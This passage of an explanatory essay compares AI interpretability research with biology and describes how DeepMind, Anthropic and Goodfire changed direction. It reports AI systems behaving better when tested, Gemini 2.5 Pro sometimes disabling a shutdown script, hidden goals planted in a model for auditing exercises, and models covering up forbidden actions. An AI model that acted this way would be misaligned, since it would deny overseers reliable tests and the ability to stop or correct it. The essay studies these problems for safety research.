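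Because neural networks are easy to copy, researchers can run tests in which someone already knows the answer, which biologists can rarely do. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. Smith and colleagues regard such exercises as a direct test of whether interpretability researchers understand anything.

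AI agents may make the biggest difference, and Cammarata counts on them to run experiments in bulk. Yeast geneticists needed many years and a great deal of machinery to make their map of gene pairs. If a person needed an hour to study each of the 459,000 neurons in the Llama model mentioned earlier, studying them all would take about 230 working years. A thousand agents working around the clock at the same speed would finish in 19 days. No one will read 459,000 reports, so the agents' descriptions have to pass automatic tests like the ones Goodfire used.

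### What is harder than in a cell

Biologists have studied the K-12 strain of *E. coli* since 1922, but AI companies replace their models within months, and an explanation of one model may not hold for the next. Researchers could agree on a standard network to study for decades, as geneticists did with the fruit fly. Smith and colleagues are wary of this because tiny models such as GPT-2 small differ so much from current ones that a finding may be a quirk of the tiny model. The methods also become outdated, since many were designed for a single pass through a network, while today's models write long chains of reasoning, call other programs and choose words partly at random.

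Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better because it was being tested, which bacteria do not do. The closest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company admitted in 2015 that the cars' software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during normal driving. In 2017, Moritz Contag and colleagues located the responsible code, which showed exactly which conditions triggered the cheating. Road tests alone could not show this.

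Most biologists also never had to guarantee anything. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane found out in 1971 how it works. Medicine can manage without knowing how a drug works because trials limit the risk. If n patients take a drug and none is harmed, the true rate of harm is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 unharmed patients would rule out a rate above one in a thousand. To rule out a failure that occurs in one conversation in a billion, a company would need three billion harmless, realistic test conversations. The difficulty of testing on that scale is a reason to want an explanation of the mechanism, but it does not make one easier to find.

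### Why two laboratories changed direction

In December 2025, Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. They now want to test each project on a task with a measurable result, such as finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model. They had spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activity, and concluded that they had learned little from the scores about whether the tool was useful. The companion post adds that researchers don't need near-complete understanding to have a significant impact.

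They also recommend trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found, without having to look inside the network, that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

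Anthropic's change followed in December 2026. Lindsey explains that the company increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misbehavior, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 can also solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write may catch fewer problems. A complete account of the mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activity into text worked well enough for Anthropic to use it in monitoring, though not as the main defense.

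Some of these reasons are about urgency, and others are about whether full understanding is possible. One way to tell them apart is to ask which would still apply if researchers had another fifty years.

| Reason | Laboratory | With fifty more years |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI may arrive in two to five years, so research should pay off soon | Google DeepMind | Disappears |
| Current models misbehave, and someone has to find out why | Anthropic | No longer competes with long-term work |
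| Autoencoders fail to reproduce part of a model's activity, and the gap is not closing | Google DeepMind | May disappear with better units |
| Networks compensate when researchers remove parts | Google DeepMind | Remains, but removing parts in combination helps |
| Long reasoning and the use of other programs make the computation far more complex | Google DeepMind | Probably remains |

The reasons for urgency do not weaken the biological precedent. Watson and Crick described DNA's structure in 1953, and the first drug made by moving a human gene into bacteria, insulin, reached patients in 1982. A funder who insisted on results within ten years would have missed it. One commenter on Smith and colleagues' post argued more generally that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.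 Both may be right, but if the dangerous period is the next few years, the modest steps matter more.

Hendrycks commented that DeepMind's change of direction had been entirely foreseeable, which suggests he sees it as confirming his argument from principle. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, partly agrees, and told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead. But Smith and colleagues write that they can't rule out success with more time and investment, and they call ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several.

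### Goodfire's bet on parts

Goodfire has moved in the other direction. Cammarata, who had himself been pessimistic, now argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly. If he is right, the third row of the table would mostly no longer apply, because nobody would need an autoencoder. The rows about backup parts and long computations would still apply. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

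Not everyone is persuaded. Chris Potts at Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job can both be roughly right, although they seem to conflict. Cammarata's estimate is about individual neuron poles. Someone could know the main job of nearly every one and still not know how the model will behave, just as someone can look up nearly every word in a foreign contract and still not know what it commits them to. A company that wants to know whether its model will help forge a prescription needs to understand how the neurons work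 together, at least in the part of the model's computation that deals with doctors.
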